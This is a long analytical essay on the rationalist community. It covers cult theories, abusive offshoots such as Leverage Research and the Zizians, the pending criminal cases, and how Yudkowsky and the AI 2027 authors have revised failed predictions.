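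Many rationalists join by reading, without a turning point or a close friend in the movement. About 1,600 people answered LessWrong's 2013 survey, and most had never been to a meetup. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100, more of them chose an engineered pandemic than AI. These readers had not converted to a single doctrine, although the share who fear AI has probably grown since. Lofland and Stark would have counted many of them as verbal converts at most.

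Later research also weakened the model. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested it in 1980 on American converts to a Japanese Buddhist movement and found good support only for personal bonds and intensive interaction. The converts described earlier crises, but people often reinterpret their past after converting, and many people who have crises never convert. Blume told his story more than a decade afterwards, so he may have reinterpreted his past too.

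### Brainwashing and the cost of leaving

Popular accounts of cults often explain conversion by brainwashing, a set of techniques that supposedly overrides a person's will. The idea comes from studies of prisoners in China and Korea in the 1950s. Most sociologists of religion reject it as an explanation of why people join new movements. They most often cite Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), which followed about a thousand people who attended Unification Church workshops near London in 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so the techniques used there can't have been irresistible. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force's report on coercive persuasion in cults because the report lacked scientific rigour.

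A minority still defends a narrower version of the brainwashing theory. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that researchers had wrongly looked for brainwashing in recruitment, when it explains why members stay. He thought an intense group can make leaving so emotionally painful that a member who wants to go feels unable to. His critics doubt that this should be called brainwashing, but it is still reasonable to measure how hard members find it to leave.

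Most rationalists can leave the community easily, since a reader can simply stop reading. Members can also criticise it severely without leaving. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, published her account of harm at MIRI on LessWrong, where it drew hundreds of comments. Leaving is much harder for someone in Berkeley whose employer, landlord, friends and partner are all rationalists. The journalist Max Read cites a Bloomberg investigation in which five women described sexual assault or misconduct by men in the community, some of them anonymously because they feared retribution. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people in the same organisation could have very good or very bad experiences, and that a major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

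Nobody seems to have tracked the rationalists' recruits and leavers as Barker tracked those of the group she studied. A researcher could do this fairly easily, because the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has run workshops for paying participants since 2012 and must have records of who attended.

### An audience, some clients and a small movement

In *The Future of Religion* (1985), Stark and William Sims Bainbridge later classified cults by how organised they are, a scheme that suits such a loose community. An audience cult has almost no organisation, and people take part by reading books and magazines or going to lectures, as most followers of astrology do. In a client cult, people pay a practitioner for a service, much as patients pay a therapist. A cult movement is a full organisation that tries to meet all its members' religious needs and may take over their lives. Stark and Bainbridge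 used the word "cult" for any religious group with new beliefs and meant no insult by it.

In Stark and Bainbridge's classification, most of LessWrong's readers would belong to an audience cult. CFAR's workshops, which cost about $3,900 in their busiest years, resemble a client cult. The few hundred people who live and work together around Lighthaven come closest to a cult movement. But Stark and Bainbridge thought that a religion had to rest on supernatural assumptions, and superintelligence as the rationalists describe it would be a physical machine. A strict reader would therefore put the whole community outside the classification and use the classification only as an analogy.

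Stark and Bainbridge also measured a group's tension with the surrounding society by how much its norms differ from other people's, how hostile each side is to the other, and how far members keep to themselves. The rationalists show moderate tension on all three measures. About one in seven respondents to LessWrong's surveys in the early 2010s preferred polyamory, a minority but a far larger share than in the general population. The hostility is mutual, since Brennan admits that the community is often unfriendly to outsiders. Members who share a group house still usually work at ordinary technology companies.

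This tension has probably fallen in one respect. In 2010, a person who feared extinction from AI held a belief that almost nobody else had heard of. Many of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey thought that extinction or something comparably bad was a real possibility. A movement can become less deviant without changing its beliefs if other people's views come closer to its own, as happened with Christianity in the fourth century and vegetarianism in the twentieth.

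The Secular Solstice is the community's most church-like custom. Raymond Arnold held the first one in New York in December 2011 for the local LessWrong group, with songs and readings partly inspired by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. He was already worried about the dangers of ritual, and wrote an essay for the forum about them as well as ritual's value. Other cities copied the event, which led to the December 2025 gathering in a dimmed hall in Berkeley.

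At the rationalists' Solstice, people sing together in the dark. Ritual of this kind can bind people to each other, and it has worked for churches, armies and football clubs. But the Solstice is held once a year, anyone may skip it, and nobody has to profess a belief to attend. Sunday Assembly, a network of secular congregations founded in London in 2013, meets more often but attracts far fewer accusations of being a cult. The rationalists presumably attract more because of what they sing about.

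### Yudkowsky's essays on cults

In December 2007, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky published a series of essays on how groups of intelligent people go wrong. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", he argued that any group with a cause, even a good one, will drift towards treating outsiders as bad and its own beliefs as sacred. Preventing this takes continuous effort, he wrote, just as a refrigerator needs power to stay cold. He thought it more useful to ask how cultish a group was than whether it was a cult.

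Yudkowsky also described two ways the drift happens. The first, an "affective death spiral", starts with a good idea. Because people like the idea, they readily believe the next good thing they hear about it, which makes them like it more, until any criticism sounds like an attack on goodness. He called the second "evaporative cooling", after a method of chilling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. When a shock hits a group, the moderates who would have restrained the rest leave first, so the group becomes more extreme on average although no individual has changed.

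Sociologists would easily recognise the second mechanism, and it gives a practical reason to keep sceptics in the group. The essays are weaker on money and housing, and contain little about what happens when your employer is also your landlord. Yudkowsky wrote mainly about errors of thought, and expected people to resist them by thinking better and tolerating dissent. Researchers at Leverage, a Bay Area organisation on the edge of the movement, spent many hours a week examining their own minds for error, and by several accounts this made things worse.

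### Black Lotus and Leverage Research

Brennan estimates that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed nobody. For the article, Brennan spoke to ten people associated with such groups and to others who remembered the community's early years. The groups that did harm differ a good deal.

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader was Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Members used ideas from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension* to free themselves from social convention, and Dill had great power over them because he supposedly understood the system best. He taught that everyone was selfish and that any kindness hid a motive. If a follower objected to something he had done, Dill asked several others to discuss it with the objector,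 then sent only the one who had taken his side. One former member thought the cynicism had done more damage than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs.

Another member had the best job of his life at the same camp. He had spent years in dead-end work before Dill put him in charge of construction, and he found that he could run a team of a dozen people. A member also told Brennan that the camp was wonderful when Dill was away. Dill himself seems to have caused most of the harm in this case.

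Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011 to study psychology and find ways of improving the world, had no comparable villain. Its original form broke up in 2019. Its researchers developed "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how all of a person's beliefs and goals fit together. In "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what he really believed. People tried to live by the results, so someone who reported in a bad moment that she didn't love her partner might end the relationship. People there later came to think that mental processes could pass between them through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually some teams had to work around one another's belief in demons to decide who would fetch the groceries, and factions fought each other with occult rituals.

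Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage employee, published a first-person account in October 2021, which Read quotes. She wrote that her team held sessions of two to six hours to identify the "demon" that a rival group had planted in them, and that staff "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government". Two months later a former colleague, writing as Cathleen, answered with *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a long defence of the project. Both accounts could be honest, because Leverage's teams kept their research secret from each other and their members had very different experiences. Brennan's interviewees said that some teams stayed basically normal to the end.

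Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Commitment and Community* (1972) helps show how Leverage differed from the community around it. Kanter compared thirty American utopian settlements of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, such as the Shakers and Oneida, and asked why nine lasted at least 25 years and the others did not. She found that the nine made more use of six practices that tie people to a group.

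| Practice | Wider rationalist community | Leverage Research before 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice: giving something up to belong | Optional, such as donating part of one's income | Long hours |
| Investment: putting in resources that one loses by leaving | Careers in AI safety, but with skills other employers want | Job, housing, meals and transport from one organisation |
| Renunciation: giving up outside ties | Uncommon, though some staff have described it | Outside friendships faded; members dated each other |
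| Communion: shared life and ritual | Group houses, reading groups, the Solstice | Shared housing, work and social life |
| Mortification: opening the private self to the group | Brief exercises with volunteers at CFAR | Sessions of several hours on a member's hidden beliefs |
| Transcendence: a sense of higher purpose | Preventing human extinction | Remaking psychology and society |

Both columns contain a grand purpose, but they differ much more in the practical rows. Kanter was explaining why groups survive, however, and a group can be strongly committed without being cruel. The Shakers, for example, used nearly all of her mechanisms. The danger at Leverage probably came from the combination of dependence and psychological exposure, since people had to reveal their weaknesses to those who also paid and housed them.

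### The dispute over MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's post prompted Taylor to write about her own time at MIRI and CFAR, organisations much closer to the centre of the community. She described psychotic breaks in which people believed demons were involved. She wrote that people with power would "debug" those below them, and that she and others had drifted from family and old friends who did not understand how important the work was.

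Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, replied in the comments that Taylor had blamed the wrong people. He attributed much of the trouble to a circle around Michael Vassar, the former head of MIRI, which in his account encouraged people to distrust society, take psychedelic drugs and avoid psychiatrists. Taylor disputed this in a further post. Vassar also disagreed, which Alexander noted in an update to his comment. By then the two men agreed that several related psychotic episodes had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network, but on little else.

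An outsider can't settle who was responsible from these posts, since all three people were involved and the patients' records are private. The undisputed facts are still serious. People who think their small workplace may decide the fate of humanity are under unusual pressure, and several people in or near this one became very ill. But Taylor's account also describes an institution that left its critics free to speak. According to Brennan, CFAR was never as dysfunctional as Leverage. It tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour and dropped those that didn't seem to help, though Brennan says it sometimes blurred the line between managing people and giving them therapy.

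### Ideas or circumstances?

Many academics think the beliefs of an abusive group matter less than its practices. On this view, the group controls people through threats, sleep deprivation and isolation, and uses its doctrine only as an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, saying that isolation had made things worse but the ideas had been the core of the problem.

Rationalists value "taking ideas seriously", which means working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even by unusual means. Brennan says these habits led rationalists to take COVID-19 seriously early. But they also remove the safeguard of not acting on a bad argument one has accepted, and someone who rearranges his life around such an argument may do a lot of damage. Read, who is harsher, thinks people need to be able to dismiss an argument with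 "that sounds nuts", and that rationalists train themselves out of it. He places the movement in a Californian tradition of self-improvement that includes Scientology and est, Werner Erhard's 1970s seminar business.

Consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong, adds to the risk. If human extinction is at stake, almost any harm to oneself or others can seem small by comparison. Interviewees told Brennan that the belief also makes ordinary jobs seem pointless. Most people can't become AI safety researchers, so those who fail to get such work may join whatever project will take them, or spend years trying to fix the flaws they think are stopping them from saving the world.

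But ideas alone can't explain the difference between Benton House and Leverage, because residents of both believed they were helping to save the future. The best evidence comes from inside Leverage, where everyone had the same legal employer and much of the same theory. Teams with a concrete aim, such as the one that developed the cryptocurrency Reserve, tended to stay sane, while teams that spent their days on long sessions about psychology did not. Steadier people may have chosen the concrete projects, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits Brennan's observation that groups do better when they can learn from the outside world that they have failed.

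Personal circumstances matter too. Brennan reports that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position, with mental illness, past abuse, no job or barely enough money for Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off. One interviewee thought the early community had looked after such people, but that its members stopped helping others once their own lives were in order. Brennan isn't sure, and thinks the community supports many vulnerable people but also fails many. The article's most useful advice is that people should keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and have friends who aren't rationalists.

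### The Zizians

The press calls the violent offshoot the Zizians after LaSota, who blogs as Ziz. LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to work on AI safety. According to Read, a senior person at CFAR told LaSota that she would probably do the cause more harm than good. By 2019 she had turned against the institutions, partly because she believed unproven accusations of sexual crimes at MIRI. In November of that year she and three others, in Guy Fawkes masks, blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion. A SWAT team came and police arrested all four. Rationalists put up a website to warn people about her.

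LaSota's philosophy combined strict veganism with a theory that each half of the brain is a separate person. According to a sympathetic writer quoted by Read, in this theory one person in twenty has a single good hemisphere, one in four hundred has two, and everyone else is neutral or evil. LaSota and her friends tried to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time, and one of them, Maia Pasek, reportedly died by suicide during the experiments.

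The idea that Brennan considers most dangerous came from decision theory. Yudkowsky and others had argued that it can be rational to refuse blackmail even when refusing leaves you worse off, because nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to give in. In Brennan's account, the Zizians turned this into a rule to always escalate when threatened. The rule deters only opponents who know about it and can predict that it will be followed. A landlord with an eviction order doesn't know his tenants' decision theory, so the rule can't deter him and leads to a fight instead. Brennan is sure that the rule explains the violence but concedes that anything said about life inside the group is speculative, because no former members talk.

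Investigators link the group to six deaths. No court has convicted anyone of causing any of the deaths, as far as press coverage up to late November 2026 shows.

In November 2022, someone ran a sword through Curtis Lind, days before police were due to evict several of the group from his land in Vallejo, California. Lind, their landlord, survived and shot two people, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors have charged Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham with attempting to murder Lind. The two also face a murder charge over Borhanian's death, because Californian law can hold people responsible for a death that occurs during their felony, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial*. The court paused Dao's case over doubts about competence to stand trial. Lind was to have been the main witness, but someone stabbed him to death in January 2025. WHYY's *A year after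 border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, with that murder.

Richard and Rita Zajko died in their Pennsylvania home on 31 December 2022, their daughter Michelle's thirtieth birthday. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged her with murder in June 2026 and believe she didn't act alone. She denies the charge and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. Barmann's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (2026) notes that the district attorney acknowledged there was still no "smoking gun".

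The last two deaths came three days after Lind's, in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont that killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German programmer. Teresa Youngblut, the driver, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Youngblut's lawyers have questioned the accuracy of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing in September was the first in the case in more than a year. The judge set another for 23 November because she was unhappy with how slowly evidence was being shared (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

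LaSota herself faces no charge over any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026). Pennsylvania has also charged her with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 she won the right to represent herself in the gun case. On 24 November the judge refused to release her before trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger. The only available report of that decision, *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* (Ngo), is openly hostile to her but quotes the judge's order.

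LaSota's lawyers told the court that she rejects the name Zizian and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. Snyder's case supports her denial a little, because he seems to have had hardly any contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, it is hard to see how she could have controlled him through isolation or sleep deprivation. But he did have a personal tie to the group, having applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut two months earlier. A jury could reach a verdict on the killings without deciding whether the defendants were a cult.

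### Apocalyptic belief and violence

Researchers who study violent religious movements mostly agree that apocalyptic belief alone is not enough to cause violence. Millions of Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expect Armageddon but refuse to serve in armies. Lorne Dawson, a Canadian sociologist, found that the groups behind the best-known disasters of the late twentieth century combined apocalyptic beliefs, heavy dependence on a charismatic leader and isolation from outsiders. Even groups with all three traits usually stay peaceful, so he looked for what happens just before a group turns violent.

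Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony divided the causes of violence into those inside a group and those outside it, such as hostile neighbours, journalists or police. They gave particular weight to what they called exemplary dualism, in which members see actual people and institutions as embodiments of absolute good or evil. Catherine Wessinger added in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) that violent groups are usually defending their "ultimate concern", the goal that matters most to them. She distinguished groups that outsiders attack, such as the Branch Davidians at Waco, from fragile groups that turn violent as their own project fails, such as Jonestown. She also described revolutionary groups that believe they must overthrow the existing order by force.

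If the allegations are true, the Zizians fit these accounts well. LaSota sorted humanity into good people and the rest. The group had cut itself off from most of its former friends, lost members to suicide, fought the police and run out of money for rent. In Wessinger's terms it looks fragile, with some elements of the revolutionary type. Its isolation, dualism and rule about escalation distinguish it from the wider community. Tens of thousands of people fear AI and have never hurt anyone, so that fear doesn't set the group apart. LaSota's friends also seem to have cared at least as much about animals as about AI.

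The wider community has the apocalyptic belief and little else on Dawson's list. Its members argue with Yudkowsky, and many work for the companies they fear. That could change if a government banned the movement's organisations or if enough people came to see AI leaders as murderers. Robbins and Anthony's work suggests watching for both. It also gives opponents a reason to be careful, since calling a nervous group a death cult can push it further from the people who might calm it down.

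### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 hardly resembles the cases that Dawson and Wessinger studied, in which members of a group lived with or answered to a leader. The suspect cited Yudkowsky as an influence, but nothing reported about him suggests that anybody gave him orders. He reportedly has a mental illness. Research on people who act alone in attacking public figures would be a better guide to the attack than research on cults.

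Mental illness doesn't make his reading irrelevant, though. Most people with a mental illness never attack anyone, and those who do must still choose a target. A man who believes that Altman's company may kill his family has a reason to choose Altman. Critics have pointed out for years that Yudkowsky's language encourages this kind of reasoning. In a 2023 Time article, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

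Yudkowsky meant a state enforcing an agreement, as states already threaten force over nuclear weapons, and he condemned the attack on Altman. His argument also gives an attacker no excuse. He believes that a halt must cover every company and country, so hurting one executive would leave the danger unchanged and make a treaty less likely. A reader in the middle of a breakdown may not follow the argument that far. The same is true of people who hear that abortion is murder or that oil companies are destroying the planet, but few would conclude that nobody may state those beliefs. A speaker may still owe his audience a clear and repeated rejection of violence, and Brennan thinks rationalists should talk more about acts, such as murder, that remain wrong however good the argument for them seems.

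### The missing comparison

Nobody has measured whether abusive groups arise more often among rationalists than in similar subcultures, a comparison that both critics and defenders need. Brennan's title asks why there are so many rationalist cults, but one interviewee doubted that there were so many. This person said that abuse, bad workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, and that the rationalist cases are simply more interesting to talk about.

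It is unclear whether half a dozen groups in about fifteen years is a lot. A researcher would need to know how many people had belonged to the community in that time, and the rate could differ a hundredfold depending on whether one counts the few hundred around Lighthaven or everyone who has read the Sequences. The researcher would also need the same figures for other young, mobile and idealistic people, for example in start-ups, meditation centres, radical politics or evangelical churches. Brennan points out that many groups around the Bay Area have been preoccupied with psychology without Yudkowsky's influence, from the Esalen Institute to Circling, a practice in which people sit together and discuss how they feel about each other.

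Reporting distorts the count in both directions. Rationalists write long public accounts of what went wrong, which makes their failures unusually easy to find. But Brennan left several groups unnamed to protect people's privacy, and members of the worst groups may never speak publicly. To study this fairly, researchers would have to choose which subcultures to compare before looking at their scandals, and they would have to count the group houses where people did ordinary things such as learning to drive and cooking eggs.

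## How has the community responded when its predictions failed?

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky began publishing predictions about technology with specific dates, several of which have passed. Critics who regard the rationalists as a doomsday cult often assume that believers respond to a failed prediction by believing more firmly and trying harder to convert other people. This assumption comes largely from one 1956 study, and recent archival work has seriously weakened it.

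### The flood of December 1954

In *When Prophecy Fails*, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to these, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would collect the believers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers pretended to believe and joined the group to watch what happened when no flood came.

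Festinger's theory was that people who hold two conflicting beliefs feel a discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and try to reduce it. A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily abandon the belief, and can't deny that the day has passed. But he can look for converts, because a belief seems truer when more people share it. Festinger and his colleagues therefore predicted that deeply committed members would preach more after the failure if they had other believers around them, and reported that this happened. Early on 21 December, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had been avoiding reporters began to telephone them.

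In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) checked the book against magazines of the time and the researchers' own notes, some newly unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. One of Martin's messages in the spring of 1954 told her to "spread the news", and her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent announcements to editors, two of which were printed. The book also judged similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, which the book treated as part of a period of little preaching. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presented this as an example of her preaching technique.

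The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first excuse, walked out, and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead gave a speech about why he could not allow himself to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin then began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens, and she and a colleague helped to stop a child welfare inquiry into the Laughead family. Researchers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

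Kelly's evidence of earlier recruitment and of interference is strong, but his claim that belief simply died is less convincing. The group did break up, and Martin never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. But in 1955 Laughead told a UFO magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a reinterpretation than an admission of error. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in contact with aliens. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this, and that he had weakened the idea of cognitive dissonance less than he thought.

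### Other failed prophecies

Scholars of religion had doubted the claim that groups preach more after a failed prophecy long before Kelly. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, proposed dropping it because nobody had replicated it. He cites a Pentecostal group of about 135 people who spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They came out saying the experience had strengthened their faith, but made no extra effort to recruit, although reporters were watching. Jon Stone objected in *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) that researchers had reduced Festinger's theory to the claim about preaching.

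Melton thought that groups usually deny that their prophecies failed. They decide that the event took place invisibly, which he called spiritualisation, and they comfort one another and renew their commitment, which he called reaffirmation. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. After a night of waiting in his barn, Hiram Edson concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven that day. Nobody could check this claim, and the Seventh-day Adventists, who adopted it, still exist.

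Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed the published cases and found that many groups survive a failed prophecy. He judged that the Lubavitch Hasidim had come through quite well and that Chen Tao, a Taiwanese movement, had survived in a weaker state. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that scholars find surviving groups more easily than dead ones, and that two of Melton's five examples of survival had broken up at once. He argues that collapse is the most common outcome, but that groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that depend on a leader's private revelations.

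Only a modest part of the 1956 theory remains. Believers often reinterpret a failed claim and turn to each other for support, but they don't reliably preach more, and many groups fall apart. The rationalists' survival therefore doesn't show that they explained their failures away. Kelly's last finding suggests they would have some resilience, because they also appeal to probability theory and computer science, which outsiders accept too.

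### Honest revision and rescue

Religious groups also respond to failure by choosing a new date or blaming outside interference. Scientists do both, sometimes with good reason, so neither is proof of bad faith.

In an honest revision, the forecaster says which claim failed, in its original terms. He becomes less confident in the reasoning behind it and in other conclusions that depend on that reasoning. He also makes a new claim that observation could prove wrong. A rescue changes what the failed claim meant, or protects the doctrine so that no later event can count against it. Edson's heavenly sanctuary is a clear rescue. Many real cases fall in between, as when someone admits that a date was wrong but stays just as sure of the next one.

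Probability theory supplies a further check, which Yudkowsky himself explained to his readers in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected Evidence". For any hypothesis H and possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's confidence in a claim today must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result of a test, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives the AI-risk argument a 50 per cent chance of being right and thinks an experiment is equally likely to go either way. If an alarming result would raise her confidence to 70 per cent, a reassuring one must lower it to 30 per cent. Someone who would grow more worried whatever the result breaks this rule.

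### Yudkowsky's record

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious. Yudkowsky said no and added that after a mistake "you need to avoid the temptation to go defensive", advice that has applied to him several times.

| Year | What he said | What happened | How he responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Superintelligence would discover what is right and do it | No event tested this | Rejected the argument in the early 2000s and later explained its errors |
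| 1999 | Nanotechnology that could destroy the planet would probably arrive by 2010 | It did not | Disowned his early writing as a whole |
| 2001 | His institute's AI would surpass humans by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not | Disowned his early writing as a whole |
| 2008 | A small team with a new insight and little computing power would probably make the breakthrough | Progress came with huge amounts of computing power and data | Admitted surprise at some results and claimed others as support |
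| 2016 | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would lose to the champion Lee Sedol | It won 4–1 | Said publicly that he had lost a bet of thousands of dollars |
| 2022 | Humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time | Undecided | Turned from research to campaigning for a ban |

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, is the most careful published attack on Yudkowsky's record. It collects most of the early failures, though Garfinkel warned that he had cherry-picked them and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a full survey. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI risk deserved extremely serious attention, but he had the impression that a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. He worried most about newcomers, who might defer too readily to Yudkowsky's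 near-certainty.

The clearest failed predictions are the dates Yudkowsky gave in 1999 and 2001, when he was about twenty. Garfinkel thinks they are still informative, because Yudkowsky was already highly confident that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone by default, though one can argue that nobody should have to answer for predictions made at that age. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was also a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which at first meant to build a superintelligence before anyone could build nanotechnological weapons.

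Yudkowsky has since told readers to assume that a different person with the same name wrote anything from 2001 or earlier. This is a broad admission, but he doesn't identify the habit of mind that produced two wrong dates, so readers can't tell whether he still has it. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's essays about his youth mostly explain why he was slow to fear AI, and found nothing in them about overconfident forecasting.

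### The reversal on values

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind about machine values much more fully in a series of essays in 2008, with titles such as *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument that had convinced him in 1997. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero and no choice is better than any other, so one can ignore this possibility and act as if life does have a meaning. Humans had failed to agree on what the meaning is, so he thought they should build a superintelligence to find out. If it wiped out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, and building it would not have been a mistake in either case.

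He wrote that his hidden error was to assume that any mind that worked out what it "should" do would feel compelled to do it. A machine could understand what people mean by "right" and not care. He also accused himself of a double standard, because he had searched opposing arguments for any flaw but asked only whether he was allowed to believe his own. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dates his change of mind to when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, which steers the world towards particular outcomes, whatever those outcomes are.

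This is his best case of honest revision. He identified the faulty step in his reasoning and, after correcting it, saw his institute's original plan as a threat to humanity rather than a way to save it. But an argument changed his mind, so the episode is weak evidence of how he reacts when events go against him. He also wrote his account from memory, admitted that he was unsure of the order and the years, and said that he couldn't bear to reread his old work. He still believed that a superintelligence would soon decide everything.

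### Deep learning

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers find some deep insights and write a program that can improve its own code. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had developed nanotechnology. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge.

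Deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, has so far fit Hanson's side of this exchange better, as Garfinkel notes, although Hanson did not foresee it either. Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks for years. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected the technology to become. He had also underestimated what a neural network could do in the case of AlphaGo. In these cases he expected too little of AI, which doesn't fit the picture of a man who only ever predicts the end too soon.

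Yudkowsky was less ready to concede the debate with Hanson. In 2017 a new version of AlphaGo taught itself Go in a few days without studying human games, and he counted this as evidence for his side. He had a point, because a fairly simple and general method had quickly overtaken years of specialised work. But neither man had said in 2008 which results would count for whom, so each could later pick the ones that suited him. We still don't know whether progress will jump once AI systems do most of the research.

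In 2021 Yudkowsky made a forecast that was easier to score. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, and they gave different odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent and Christiano 8 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. Longterm Wiki, which compiles such claims, marks Yudkowsky's forecast as correct. That is generous, since at 16 per cent he could still have thought the result unlikely. It is fairer to say that the result was about twice as probable on his view as on Christiano's and should move an undecided observer slightly towards him.

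### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a strategy of "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to make its end more dignified by improving the odds of survival, however small. He proposed to measure dignity on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling a tiny chance of survival earned one extra bit of dignity. Readers could take the post as a joke because of its date, but he repeated the pessimism seriously in June.

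The post partly resembles Melton's reaffirmation, since Yudkowsky encourages a disappointed group to value its own conduct, which can be dignified whatever happens to the world. But he said the research programme had failed, rather than claiming it had succeeded in some invisible way, and by early 2024 MIRI had made public communication and policy its priority. Donors normally want an organisation to give up its main activity if it isn't working. His forecast is harder to assess, because he predicted near-certain doom without giving a date.

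### Grading *AI 2027*

Others in the community have made forecasts that outsiders can check more easily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and surpass people at everything by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems exterminate humanity around 2030. The early chapters made numerical forecasts, including that AI agents would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The best published score that summer was about 75 per cent.

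Early in 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted speed, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that speed, events set at the end of 2027 in the story would arrive around the middle of 2029. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had already moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2028 to around 2030. But in April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, partly because the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing faster than it had assumed.

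The AI Futures Project changed its estimates before the deadline, in both directions, and gave a measured reason each time. A hostile reader may still compare it to the Millerites, some of whom chose 1854 after their 1844 prediction failed. But date-setting groups change the date once it has passed, so they can only move it later. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous physicist outside the project, found faults in the model behind the dates. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, accepted some of them and revised the model.

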